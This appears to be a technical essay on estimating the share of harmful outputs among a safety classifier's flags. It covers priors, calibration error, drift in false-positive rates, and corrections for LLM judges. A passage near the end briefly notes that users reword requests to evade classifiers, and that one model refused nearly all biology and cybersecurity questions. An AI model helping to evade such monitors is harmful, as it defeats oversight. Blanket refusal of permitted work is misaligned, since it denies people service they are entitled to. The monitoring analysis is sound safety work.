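Babenov and Satunin first simulated data with no signal, so every detection was a false alarm. They made the off measurement five times as large as the on measurement and varied the expected background, b, from 0 to 20 counts in steps of 0.1. For each value, they ran 100,000 simulations with the tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rates of the Li–Ma test and the test with Jeffreys's prior stayed very close to the 5% target when b was above 2.5, and both tests controlled false alarms well down to about b = 0.5. The flat prior's rate reached 8% when b was below 2, while the scale-invariant prior's rate fell towards zero. Even at b = 20, the flat prior's rate was roughly 6% and the scale-invariant prior's was roughly 4%.

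The researchers then added signals of different strengths to backgrounds of 2.5, 10 and 40. The test with Jeffreys's prior missed fewer signals than the Li–Ma test, by up to about 2 percentage points at backgrounds of 2.5 and 10 and by less at 40. The flat prior missed the fewest signals and the scale-invariant prior missed the most, as expected from their false-alarm rates.

The paper recommends Jeffreys's prior for backgrounds below about 40, but a gain of 2 points only modestly supports the "superiority" in its title. Some of the gain may also come from small differences in the tests' actual false-alarm rates, because the researchers matched only the nominal rates.

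Example C has a background of about 100, beyond the range where the choice matters. Suppose the operator also ran 50,000 known-harmless outputs through the classifier and got 500 flags. The Li–Ma p-value for the 109 live flags would be 21%. The posterior probability that the live average was no higher than the background would be 20% to 22% under all three priors. None of the tests would detect a signal, although the batch contains about 10 harmful outputs.

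All four tests failed when the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows (*overdispersion*). Babenov and Satunin simulated this with a negative binomial distribution and a background of 10. False alarms began to increase when the variance was about 10% above the Poisson value, and kept increasing for every test as the variance grew. Doubling the variance would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 12%, by a rough normal approximation.

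This is a serious concern for a safety classifier, because flags can arrive in clusters. One user might repeat a harmless but borderline request hundreds of times. Changing the prior would not help. An operator can check for clustering by counting the flags on known-harmless traffic each day and comparing the variance of the daily counts with their average.

These tests check only whether a signal exists and do not estimate the harmful fraction. In a large enough batch, a test could detect harmful outputs with near certainty even if they made up only 1% of the flags.

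### How often the intervals contain the true value

A frequentist can test a Bayesian interval by simulating many data sets and measuring its *coverage*, the share of the time it contains the true value. A 95% credible interval does not guarantee 95% coverage for every true value. Porter checked 68% intervals from uniform and Jeffreys priors with a known background of 5 and found coverage above 68% for some signals and below it for others.

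Casadei (2011), in *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments*, studied a *reference prior*, which is calculated to maximise the information the analyst lacks before the experiment. The aim is a result that depends only on the model and the data, although the analyst still supplies a gamma prior for the background. The reference prior for the signal is highest at zero and decreases as the signal grows.

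Casadei tested its coverage with an expected background of 2 counts, so few that large-sample theory may not hold. When the background estimate was uncertain by 10%, coverage varied fairly evenly around the intended level. When it was uncertain by 100%, coverage was usually higher than intended, except when the true signal was very small. Among single-number summaries of the posterior, the peak was usually within one count of the true signal, while the mean and median tended to be too high.

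The full reference prior is an infinite series, which has discouraged physicists from using it. Casadei (2014), in *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments II*, therefore recommends a simpler version that treats the background as exactly known. It is proportional to 1/√(s + b), where s is the average signal and b is the background. After n counts, the posterior for s + b is Gamma(n + ½, 1), restricted to values above b. For Example C, with b = 100, the posterior mean is 12.8 harmful flags, compared with 13.1 from a flat prior.

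The methods differ most when the count is zero. A flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 3.0 for the average signal, whatever the background. With the reference prior and a 10% background uncertainty, the limit rises from 2.55 to 2.96 as the expected background increases from 0.5 to 8 counts. Casadei notes that this calculation ignores the fact that a count of zero means no background events occurred. Leaving the background out of the model gives a limit of 1.92. The Feldman–Cousins limit, by contrast, generally falls as the expected background rises.

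Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, consider that last pattern unreasonable because the background and the signal are independent. They propose a Bayesian interval that contains every value the data made more probable. After a count of zero, this interval does not depend on the background. The analyst does not set its coverage directly but can raise it by collecting more data.

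The interval was also tested with an unknown background. In one example, the background averaged 5 events per measurement and the signal averaged 1, and the analyst's prior gave a 95% probability that the background was between 4.5 and 5.5. The interval's coverage was at least 68% with one measurement, 86% with ten and 93% with a hundred. For a simulated set of ten measurements with 57 events in total, the interval ran from 0 to 1.87. It contained the true signal, but the data slightly favoured the hypothesis of no signal. When the signal averaged 5 and the background only 1, uncertainty about the background hardly changed the interval, which was 3.22 to 6.32, compared with 3.33 to 6.34 for a known background.

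Evans and Zheng compare their interval with Feldman–Cousins only for a known background, and one of their numbers appears to be wrong. For the same 57 events and a background of 1, they give a Feldman–Cousins interval of 3.50 to 5.13 at about 90% confidence. This excludes a signal of 5.2, even though such a signal would produce 57 or fewer events about 29% of the time. A normal approximation gives an upper end near 6. Their finding that their interval performs better therefore needs checking.

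### Whether any prior is uninformative

Frühwirth and Mitaroff, citing Stark's *Constraints versus Priors* (2015), reject the label "uninformative" that statisticians often give to the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors. Uniform and Jeffreys priors assign a definite probability to every range of values, so using either one means assuming which values are likely. Haldane's prior is the limit of a sequence of Beta priors that put more and more weight near q = 0 and q = 1. In the limit, half the probability is at each of these values.

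The priors can differ greatly. Before the classifier screens any outputs, the probability that it will flag less than 2% of them is 2% under the uniform prior, 9% under Jeffreys's prior and 50% in the limit of Haldane's prior. An operator who expects harm to be rare would find the uniform prior's figure far too low.

One defence of such a prior is that it need not describe anyone's beliefs. Casadei took this position in 2011, calling the reference prior a mathematical device. The reference prior could not describe a belief anyway, because the area under its curve is infinite. This defence answers the charge that the prior misstates the analyst's beliefs, but it also weakens the usual reading of a 95% posterior probability as a degree of belief. The coverage studies then become an important reason to trust the interval.

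Casadei is more critical of the flat prior, which no formal rule produces for this problem and which gives "absurdly high weights to large values of the signal". The flat prior's main appeal is convenience, but the simplified reference prior is just as easy to use.

Evans and Zheng offer a different defence. They accept that priors are subjective but argue that the statistical model is too, and that analysts can check both against the data. Their check calculates the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed. In Example A, the informative prior passes easily, because it predicts about 165 flags, give or take 56, and the classifier raises 140. In Example C, the same prior predicts about 1,500 flags, and the classifier raises 109. The probability of a result at least this improbable is below 1 in 100,000, so the check would reject the prior that raised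 the estimate from 10 to 18.

A prior can pass this check and still strongly influence the answer when data are scarce. Evans and Zheng tried 20 priors on results from KARMEN 2, an experiment that looked for neutrinos changing from one type to another. Its first run recorded no events, although the expected background was 2.88 events. The upper end of their interval for the signal ranged from 0.73 to 2.74, depending on the prior. A later result of 11 events, with an expected background of 12.3, narrowed that range to between 0.49 and 0.73.

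## When the classifier's error rates are themselves estimates

Except in the on/off design, every estimate from the flagged count has so far treated the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as known. Frühwirth and Mitaroff can do this because a physicist who wants a more precise rate can simulate more events. An operator of a safety classifier has to collect real outputs and determine which are harmful, so the calibration set may be small. When harm is rare, a small error in β can shift the estimate by more than the whole signal.

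### How many harmless outputs it takes

Suppose the operator in Example B measures β by running m₀ known-harmless outputs through the classifier. The measured rate has a standard error of √(β(1 − β)/m₀), which is 0.31 percentage points when β is 1% and m₀ is 1,000. The live traffic contains 99,900 harmless outputs, so an error of that size changes the estimated number of false positives by 314, more than three times the 90 harmful outputs the classifier flagged.

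To reduce the error to s false positives among G harmless outputs, the operator needs

m₀ = β(1 − β)(G/s)².

An error of 20 false positives corresponds to about 250,000 known-harmless outputs. The table shows the effect on the harmful fraction, φ. Its last column gives the number of randomly chosen flags reviewers could label to get the same precision.

| Known-harmless outputs | Error in false positives | Standard error of φ | Equivalent number of labelled flags |
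|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 314 | 29.3 points | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9.6 points | 8 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 4.0 points | 46 |
| 250,000 | 20 | 3.4 points | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.9 points | 87 |

The number of false positives in a batch also varies by chance, with variance Gβ(1 − β). Uncertainty about β adds G/m₀ times that variance. The total variance therefore doubles when the calibration set has as many harmless outputs as the live traffic, and β can be treated as known only when the calibration set is several times larger than the traffic. Example A has only 1,000 harmless outputs, but a calibration set of 1,000 would still raise the standard error of φ from 3.3 points to 6.2.

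Screening more traffic makes the flagged share more precise but doesn't reduce the error in β, so an operator with 1,000 known-harmless outputs could screen a billion live ones and still have a standard error of about 29 points. Averaging over weeks doesn't reduce the error in β because the same error affects every week. With 100,000 known-harmless outputs, an error of one standard error in β would shift each weekly estimate of the number of harmful outputs by 35 in the same direction. Over a year that adds up to more than 1,800, while the random errors in the weekly flagged counts would add up to about 270.

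The calibration outputs also have to be harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the operator would overestimate the false positives in Example B by about 9, a tenth of the signal. Reviewers could find most of the harmful ones by reading only the calibration outputs that the classifier flags, but in a set of 250,000 they would have to read about 2,500, which is far more work than labelling 67 live flags.

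### The variance, term by term

The frequentist remedy is to include the calibration errors in the standard error. Write m₁ for the number of known-harmful outputs in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimated prevalence, which in the notation used here is

Var(θ) = [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − θ)²β(1 − β)/m₀ + θ²ε(1 − ε)/m₁] / J².

The three terms in the bracket come from errors in the estimates of the flagged share, the false-positive rate β and the sensitivity ε. The error in β is weighted by 1 − θ because β applies only to harmless outputs, and the error in ε is weighted by θ because ε applies only to harmful ones. In Example B, with 1,000 known-harmless and 100 known-harmful outputs, the terms correspond to standard errors of 37, 353 and 3 in the estimated number of harmful outputs, so error in the false-positive rate accounts for 99% of the variance.

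The bracket is divided by J² because the prevalence estimate is (q − β)/J. A small J magnifies every error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* credits this result to Lang and Reiczigel (2014). Halving J would quadruple the variance if the bracket stayed the same.

The same method gives the variance of the harmful fraction:

Var(φ) = [(εβ/q)²q(1 − q)/N + ε²(1 − θ)²β(1 − β)/m₀ + β²θ²ε(1 − ε)/m₁] / (qJ)².

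In Example B, the three terms correspond to standard errors of 2.8, 29.2 and 0.003 points. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost no error because its two effects nearly cancel. If the sensitivity is lower than the operator thought, the same excess of flags implies more harmful outputs, but the classifier flagged a smaller share of them.

For the same reason, a low J degrades the estimate of φ less when it comes from low sensitivity than when it comes from a high false-positive rate. The estimated number of harmful flags is the excess, F − βN, multiplied by ε/J. If the sensitivity in Example B fell from 90% to 31%, J would fall from 0.89 to 0.30, but ε/J would rise only from 1.01 to 1.03. If J fell to 0.30 because the false-positive rate rose to 60%, ε/J would be 3.

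J is also an estimate. The judge with a J of about 0.09 on another model's biology answers had a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the calibration data could not show that its verdicts were informative. A second judge scored 0.18 on the same answers, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.34. Linear error propagation breaks down when J, the denominator of the correction, might be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting J with its interval before correcting anything, and treating a low J as a reason to distrust every estimate rather than to look for a better formula.

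The variance formula also shows how to divide a calibration sample between harmless and harmful outputs. For estimating prevalence, the best ratio is about 7 harmless outputs to each harmful one in Example A and about 330 to 1 in Example B. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot sample of about 10 outputs of each kind and using the measured error rates to set the ratio. That pilot would be too small for Example B, where 10 harmless outputs would produce no flags nine times out of ten.

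A random sample of traffic is a poor calibration set for measuring sensitivity when harm is rare. In Example B, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one harmful output on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance for this design and finds that other estimators can have a smaller one.)

### Intervals that allow for calibration error

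Lang and Reiczigel's interval, which Lee and colleagues adopt, applies the variance formula to adjusted counts. The analyst adds one flagged and one unflagged output to both the harmful and the harmless groups in the calibration set, so k false positives among m₀ harmless outputs give a false positive rate of (k + 1)/(m₀ + 2). For a 95% interval, the analyst also adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the live traffic counts. The analyst then shifts the centre of the interval by a small correction and cuts off any part below 0 or above 100%.

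In Example B, the true number of harmful outputs is 100. When the classifier's error rates are estimated from 1,000 known-harmless and 100 known-harmful outputs, the interval for that number runs from 0 to about 720. With 250,000 known-harmless outputs, it runs from 18 to 189.

Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several intervals by drawing 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes and simulating each one 1,000 times. Three of the intervals treated the measured error rates as exact, and each had coverage below 95%, often far below, in more than three-quarters of the combinations. Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which allows for calibration error but uses a cruder normal approximation, also did badly. Lang and Reiczigel's interval and a Bayesian interval with flat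 priors both had coverage close to 95%, and the Bayesian one was slightly shorter.

The two successful methods are closely related because, as Flor and colleagues point out, adding one success and one failure to a calibration count is the same as using a flat Beta(1, 1) prior. Allowing for calibration error therefore mattered much more than the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods. But the study is weak evidence about traffic like Example B's, because the simulated prevalence was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% and so was below 1% in only about one combination in a hundred.

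### Kelly's solution for the selected events

A Bayesian gives ε and β their own posteriors and averages over them. Kelly worked out this approach for particle physics in 1999. With flat priors, the calibration counts give Beta posteriors for ε and β, just as the live traffic gives one for the flagged share q.

Kelly first finds the posterior for φ with ε and β fixed. Solving the formula for φ to get q gives

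q = εβ/(ε − Jφ).

The analyst substitutes this into the posterior for q and multiplies by the slope of q with respect to φ, which is εβJ/(ε − Jφ)². The slope keeps the total probability the same when the scale changes. Finally, the analyst averages the resulting curve over the posteriors for ε and β:

p(φ) = ∫∫ p(ε) p(β) p_q(εβ/(ε − Jφ)) × εβJ/(ε − Jφ)² dε dβ,

where p_q is the posterior density of q.

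Part of this curve can lie below 0 or above 100%, and Kelly doesn't cut that part off. The share of the curve between 0 and 100% indicates whether the live counts are consistent with the error rates, and it is also the highest confidence level the analyst can report. If that share is well below 100%, Kelly advises collecting more data or changing the test.

Kelly applied the method to the discovery of the top quark by CDF, an experiment at Fermilab's Tevatron collider. CDF ran two tests on the same 203 candidate events:

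- One test had a sensitivity of 42% and a false-positive rate of 3.3%, and it selected 27 events. Kelly estimates that 22.5 of them were signal, with a 68% interval of 20.6 to 24.8.
- The other had a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 7.6%, and it selected 23 events. Kelly's estimate is 13.2, with an interval of 7.2 to 17.8, and 7% of the curve for the signal share of all 203 events lies outside the possible range.

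CDF's published figures were 20.3 and 7.6. Each equals the number of selected events minus β times all 203 candidates. This subtracts too much, because the candidates include signal events, which cannot be false positives. The mistake is small when ε is much larger than β, but for the second test it accounts for most of the difference from Kelly's estimate.

Kelly describes the result as the number of signal events in the selected sample, but the calculation omits the binomial variation from one sample to the next. Its intervals therefore apply to the long-run signal fraction and are too narrow for the fraction in the selected sample.

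Kelly also calculated how large a control sample physicists would need for a planned measurement at the Tevatron, in which background would make up about 6% of the selected events. Increasing the control sample from 1,000 to 10,000 background events would reduce the uncertainty from 0.85% to 0.6%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it only to 0.55%. In Example B, background makes up 92% of the flagged set, so estimating β requires far more calibration data.

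### Sampling Example B

The double integral has no simple solution, but a computer can approximate it with random draws:

1. Draw ε from Beta(x + 1, m₁ − x + 1), where x is the number of known-harmful outputs that got flags.
2. Draw β from Beta(k + 1, m₀ − k + 1), where k is the number of known-harmless outputs that got flags.
3. Draw q from Beta(F + 1, N − F + 1).
4. If q is below β or above ε, discard all three and start again.
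5. Calculate φ = (ε/J)(1 − β/q).
6. Repeat until there are, say, 100,000 values of φ, then take their median and the middle 95%.

To estimate the realised fraction, the analyst also draws the number of harmful flags from a binomial distribution with F trials and probability φ.

The table shows the results for Example B. The classifier flags exactly 1% of the known-harmless outputs and 90 of 100 known-harmful outputs.

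| Known-harmless outputs | Draws discarded | Median of φ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 20% | 1% to 55% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 10% | 1% to 26% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 8% | 1% to 16% |
| 250,000 | 1% | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| β known exactly | 0.3% | 8% | 3% to 14% |

With 1,000 known-harmless outputs, only 53% of Kelly's curve would lie in the possible range, so by Kelly's rule the analyst could not report a 95% interval. Discarding the impossible draws gives an interval but raises the estimate. The remaining draws are those with a low β, so the average β falls from 1.10% to 0.85%, and the median of φ is therefore 20% when the true value is 8.3%.

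With so little calibration data, the priors have a large effect. The flat prior on β adds one imaginary false positive to the 10 real ones, which raises the expected number of false positives in the live traffic by 98, more than the 90 harmful flags. Most of this increase doesn't show up in the results because the impossible values are cut off, and switching to Jeffreys's prior moves the median of φ only from 20% to 22%. The prior on prevalence matters more than the prior on β. The algorithm treats every prevalence as about equally likely, but an operator who used a Beta(1, 999) prior, with an average of 0.1%, would get a median of about 5%. With 250,000 known-harmless outputs, the flat prior on β would add less than one expected false positive.

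Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, also draws ε and β at random, but treats impossible combinations differently. The algorithm calculates a posterior for prevalence between 0 and 100% for each pair of rates, then averages these posteriors with equal weight. A pair with β above the observed flagged share therefore counts as much as any other and adds a spike of probability just above zero. In Example B with 1,000 known-harmless outputs, the median of φ would be below 4%.

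Discarding is the better rule if the calibration rates apply to the live traffic, because the live count is also evidence about the false-positive rate, β. If the classifier flagged only 1.09% of live outputs, β is unlikely to be 1.5%.

### When the calibration set produces no false positives

Suppose the operator has only 100 known-harmless outputs. If the true β is 1%, the classifier has a 37% chance of flagging none of them. The measured rate is then zero, and so is its usual standard error. Error-rate inversion would count all 1,089 live flags as harmful, with no allowance for error.

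As in the on/off design, a flat prior instead gives β a mean of 1/(n + 2) when none of n outputs is flagged. For 100 outputs, the mean is 0.98%, or about 980 false positives in the live traffic. At the 95% upper limit of 2.9%, false positives would outnumber all the flags the classifier raised, so these 100 outputs are consistent with almost any harmful fraction.

The result depends on the prior because no events passed the test. Jeffreys's prior gives an average of 0.5/(n + 1), about half as large. Kelly rejects a prior proportional to 1/β in this case because it implies that no event will ever pass.

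Zero false positives in a larger calibration set would give a lower upper limit on β. If the classifier flagged none of 550 known-harmless outputs, the 95% upper limit on β would be 0.54%. The operator of Example B could then conclude that at least half of the 1,089 flags were correct.

### An antibody survey with 50 positive tests

A public dispute in 2020 was about this problem. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times as many as had been reported.

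The test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known not to have antibodies. With a flat prior, the false-positive rate could be from 0.15% to 1.8%, which would produce between 5 and 60 false positives in the survey. The survey's 50 positive results could therefore be mostly correct or all false.

In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) put uniform priors on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and fitted one model to the survey and calibration counts together. If the error rates were known exactly, the estimated prevalence would be 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. When they treated the rates as unknown, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1.8%. These figures are not adjusted for demographics.

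*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) found the same problem with frequentist methods. It used the survey team's original calibration data, with 3 false positives among 371 people. All but one of the confidence intervals for prevalence included zero. The exception used a log-odds scale, on which an interval can never reach zero.

Baxter compares the survey team's linear error propagation with a full posterior. After the demographic adjustment, linear propagation gives a 95% interval of 1.7% to 3.9%, while the posterior with flat priors gives 0.1% to 3.5%. Linear propagation misses the posterior's extra probability near zero. Some of that extra probability comes from Baxter's equal weighting, and some comes from the flat prior on the false-positive rate. Replacing that prior with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, raises the lower end of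 the posterior interval from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The team later assembled results from 13 studies, whose false positive rates differed. Of the 3,324 people without antibodies in these studies, 16 had tested positive. If the rate had been the same in every study, the survey would have had about 16 false positives, give or take 4, and most of its 50 positive results would have been correct.

Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own specificity and sensitivity, drawn from a common distribution whose spread was also unknown. With a weak prior on the spread, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to show how much it varied, so the model allowed a sensitivity as low as 6.5%, at which many infected people would have tested negative. With a stronger prior, under which sensitivity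 would usually vary between about 78% and 87%, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%. The median prevalence was 1.6% under both priors.

The answer depends heavily on the priors, but Gelman and Carpenter argue that it is still worth having because other methods make the same assumptions less openly. Pooling all the studies, as the survey team did, amounts to a prior under which the error rates do not vary between studies. Gelman and Carpenter's argument is convincing, but it doesn't make the stronger prior correct, and three studies are too few to test it well.

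This difficulty is smaller if the goal is only to estimate φ, the share of positive results that are correct. The 16% came from uncertainty about sensitivity, which largely cancels out of φ, although uncertainty about the false-positive rate does not.

### Two corrections from 2026

Researchers who evaluate language models face the same problem. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured how often six models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. An automatic scorer found such claims in 51.0% of answers when a follow-up message insisted that the thing existed and in 39.7% when the message was neutral, a difference of 11.3 percentage points.

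Crayton corrected each rate using 48 calibration answers for each kind of message, with Jeffreys priors and 200,000 random draws. The corrected difference was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. After the correction, the result was too uncertain to show whether the insistent message increased false claims at all.

The scorer's false-positive rate for the insistent message was estimated from only 28 answers, 5 of which it had wrongly marked as containing a claim. By the variance formula, those 28 answers account for about half of the variance in the corrected difference. Even with unlimited test answers, the interval would extend about 11 points either side of the estimate. The scorer detected all 43 real claims in the calibration answers, and the Jeffreys prior kept the calculation from fixing its sensitivity at exactly 100%.

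Crayton also had a second language model label all 300 pairs of test answers directly, which gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. This interval doesn't account for errors in the second model's labels, which no human checked.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in a given catalogue. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged whether each title was in the catalogue. It judged that 0.6% to 2.7% of each model's film recommendations were missing from it. Correcting for the judge's error rates pushed three of the four film estimates below zero.

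Ravikumar attributes this to having only three human-labelled film titles that were outside the catalogue. The judge detected all three, which with a flat prior is consistent with a sensitivity to such titles anywhere from 40% to 100%. But a corrected rate is negative because β is higher than the share of titles the judge rejected, and sensitivity affects only the size of the rate.

The published figures imply that people labelled 40 film titles that were in the catalogue and that the judge wrongly rejected one. That mistake gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the four uncorrected rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%) and lower than the fourth (2.7%). With a flat prior, one mistake in 40 is consistent with a false-positive rate from 0.6% to 13%. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. The correction worked better for toys, where about half of the labelled titles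 were outside the catalogue, changing the range from 49–61% to 44–65%.

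## When live traffic differs from the calibration data

A larger calibration set reduces random error in the classifier's measured error rates, but it doesn't correct for any difference between those rates and the rates on live traffic.

Suppose the operator of Example B measured a false-positive rate of 1% on a million harmless outputs, but the rate on this week's traffic is 2%. The classifier flags 2,088 outputs, of which 90 are harmful and 1,998 are harmless. Error-rate inversion subtracts about 1,000 expected false positives and attributes the rest to harmful outputs. It therefore estimates that 53% of the flagged outputs are harmful, when the true fraction is about 4%.

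The standard error does not reflect the problem. It would be about 1.2 points, smaller than the 2.9 points the same calibration set gives when its rates are correct. A Bayesian posterior would be just as misleading, because a million calibration outputs would keep its estimate of β very close to 1%.

Even a small rise in β matters. If β rose from 1% to 1.09%, the estimate would be twice the true fraction. A fall is easier to notice. At 0.8%, the classifier would raise about 889 flags, fewer than the 1,000 expected from false positives alone, and the operator could tell from the negative estimate that something was wrong. A rise is harder to detect because more flags could also mean more harm. If β doubled to 2%, the number of flags would nearly double, and the operator might conclude that harmful outputs had risen from 100 to more than 1,200.

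Reading 20 randomly chosen flagged outputs would usually expose the mistake, because only about one would be harmful. If 53% of flagged outputs were really harmful, fewer than one such sample in 1,000 would contain three or fewer harmful outputs.

### One threshold, two collections of prompts

False-positive rates can easily change this much. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 presumed-harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

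With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a 1% rate is 0.1 percentage points, so the rates moved by 10 to 26 standard errors. The same filters had removed duplicates, very long prompts and conversations marked as toxic from both collections. But 79% of the second collection was in English, compared with 46% of the first, and 28% of the prompts in the second collection contained markers in place of personal information.

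If β in Example B were 3.6% instead of the assumed 1%, inversion would give a harmful fraction of 74%, but the true fraction would be 2.4%. Calibrating on the second collection and screening the first would make the estimate too low. Karne found that thresholds set to flag 1% of the second collection flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the first. Rates that low would make the estimate in Example B negative.

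These figures are for users' prompts rather than model outputs. Nobody checked every prompt by hand, so some of the extra flags may have been correct. But correct flags could explain the whole increase only if harmful prompts made up at least 1% of the second collection. For the monitor that changed most, they would have to make up at least 2.6%.

An operator can allow for this kind of shift by treating the difference between the calibration and live rates as another random error, with standard deviation δ. The total error in β can then never fall below δ, however many outputs the operator labels. Chance alone would produce an error of δ in a calibration set of size

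β(1 − β)/δ².

If β is 1%, this comes to 9,900 outputs when δ is 0.1 percentage points and 99 when δ is 1 percentage point. In the second case, a million calibration outputs would be no more informative than 99 outputs drawn from live traffic.

One calibration set contains no information about δ, so an operator needs several, from different weeks or groups of users, to see how much the rate varies. Gelman and Carpenter likewise needed several studies of the antibody test.

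### Why the error rates move

A false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless output. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless outputs and 50% of harmless outputs on a borderline subject such as virology. If 1% of harmless traffic is borderline, the overall false-positive rate, β, is about 1%. If a university course brings in new users who raise the borderline share to 3%, β rises to about 2%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

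Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how large the differences between subjects can be. When its safety classifiers are triggered, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites a report by the testing company Vals AI that the model refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. A single false-positive rate for such a system would depend mostly on how many of its users asked about those subjects.

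*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic chose to make this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes β more sensitive to changes in traffic, because more of the harmless content falls on the blocked side of the threshold.

An operator can partly correct for a changed mix of subjects by measuring β separately for each one and weighting those rates by the subjects' shares of live traffic. This works as long as the rate within each subject stays the same.

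The classifier may also change. Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 to block a newly reported technique, and acknowledged that the new version flagged harmless coding requests more often. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers for new threats. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Retraining is the easiest shift to handle because the calibration outputs keep their labels, so the operator only has to run them through the new classifier.

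People who want harmful outputs may also reword their requests until the classifier misses the results, which lowers its sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity in Example B fell from 90% to 45% without the operator noticing. The classifier would flag 1,044 outputs, and inversion would correctly give a harmful fraction of 4.3%. But it would estimate only 49 harmful outputs in the traffic when there were actually 100. An operator could therefore have an accurate harmful fraction and still not notice that the classifier was missing more harmful outputs.

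Physicists face a similar risk if their simulation misrepresents reality, because simulating more events would not correct the rates. AI developers sometimes rely on simulated data too. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested a classifier for nuclear content on hundreds of synthetic prompts, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect user data. Even if a classifier flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1%, and real conversations may differ from those prompts. Physicists also have the advantage that particles don't change their behaviour to evade a selection test, as users might.

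Published tests are often a weak guide to these risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report a single estimate, with no confidence interval and no check on whether the result holds for different data. Most of them test AI models rather than classifiers, but an operator who takes error rates from a benchmark would have the same problem.

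### Sharing error rates between models

A new AI model can change a classifier's error rates even if users ask the same questions, because it writes its answers differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, examines this for language models used as graders. Reusing error rates measured on one model's answers for the next model saves labelling, but those rates may no longer be accurate.

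Write ε₀, β₀ and J₀ for the rates from the calibration set, and ε₁ and β₁ for the rates on the new material. In the notation used here, Fiedler's formula for the error in the estimated prevalence is

[θ(ε₁ − ε₀) + (1 − θ)(β₁ − β₀)]/J₀.

In Example B, ε hasn't changed and β has risen by one point, so the error is 0.999 × 0.01/0.89, or 1.12 percentage points, which is eleven times the true prevalence of 0.1%. When harm is rare, the formula gives almost all the weight to the change in β. For graders, θ is the share of correct answers, which is usually large, so a change in sensitivity matters more.

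Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. In one set, the grader's J varied but always differed by 0.05 between the two models. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the problem grew as J fell. The other set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison had a larger bias and lower coverage than the grader's raw verdicts.

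Measuring separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias but left a large random error. PPI++, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers, kept its coverage close to 95% throughout.

Fiedler then tested real answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the final answers. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared error rates came from Qwen's answers alone, as they would if Qwen were already in use and Gemma 3 were new.

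On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimated difference under each grader, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
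| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

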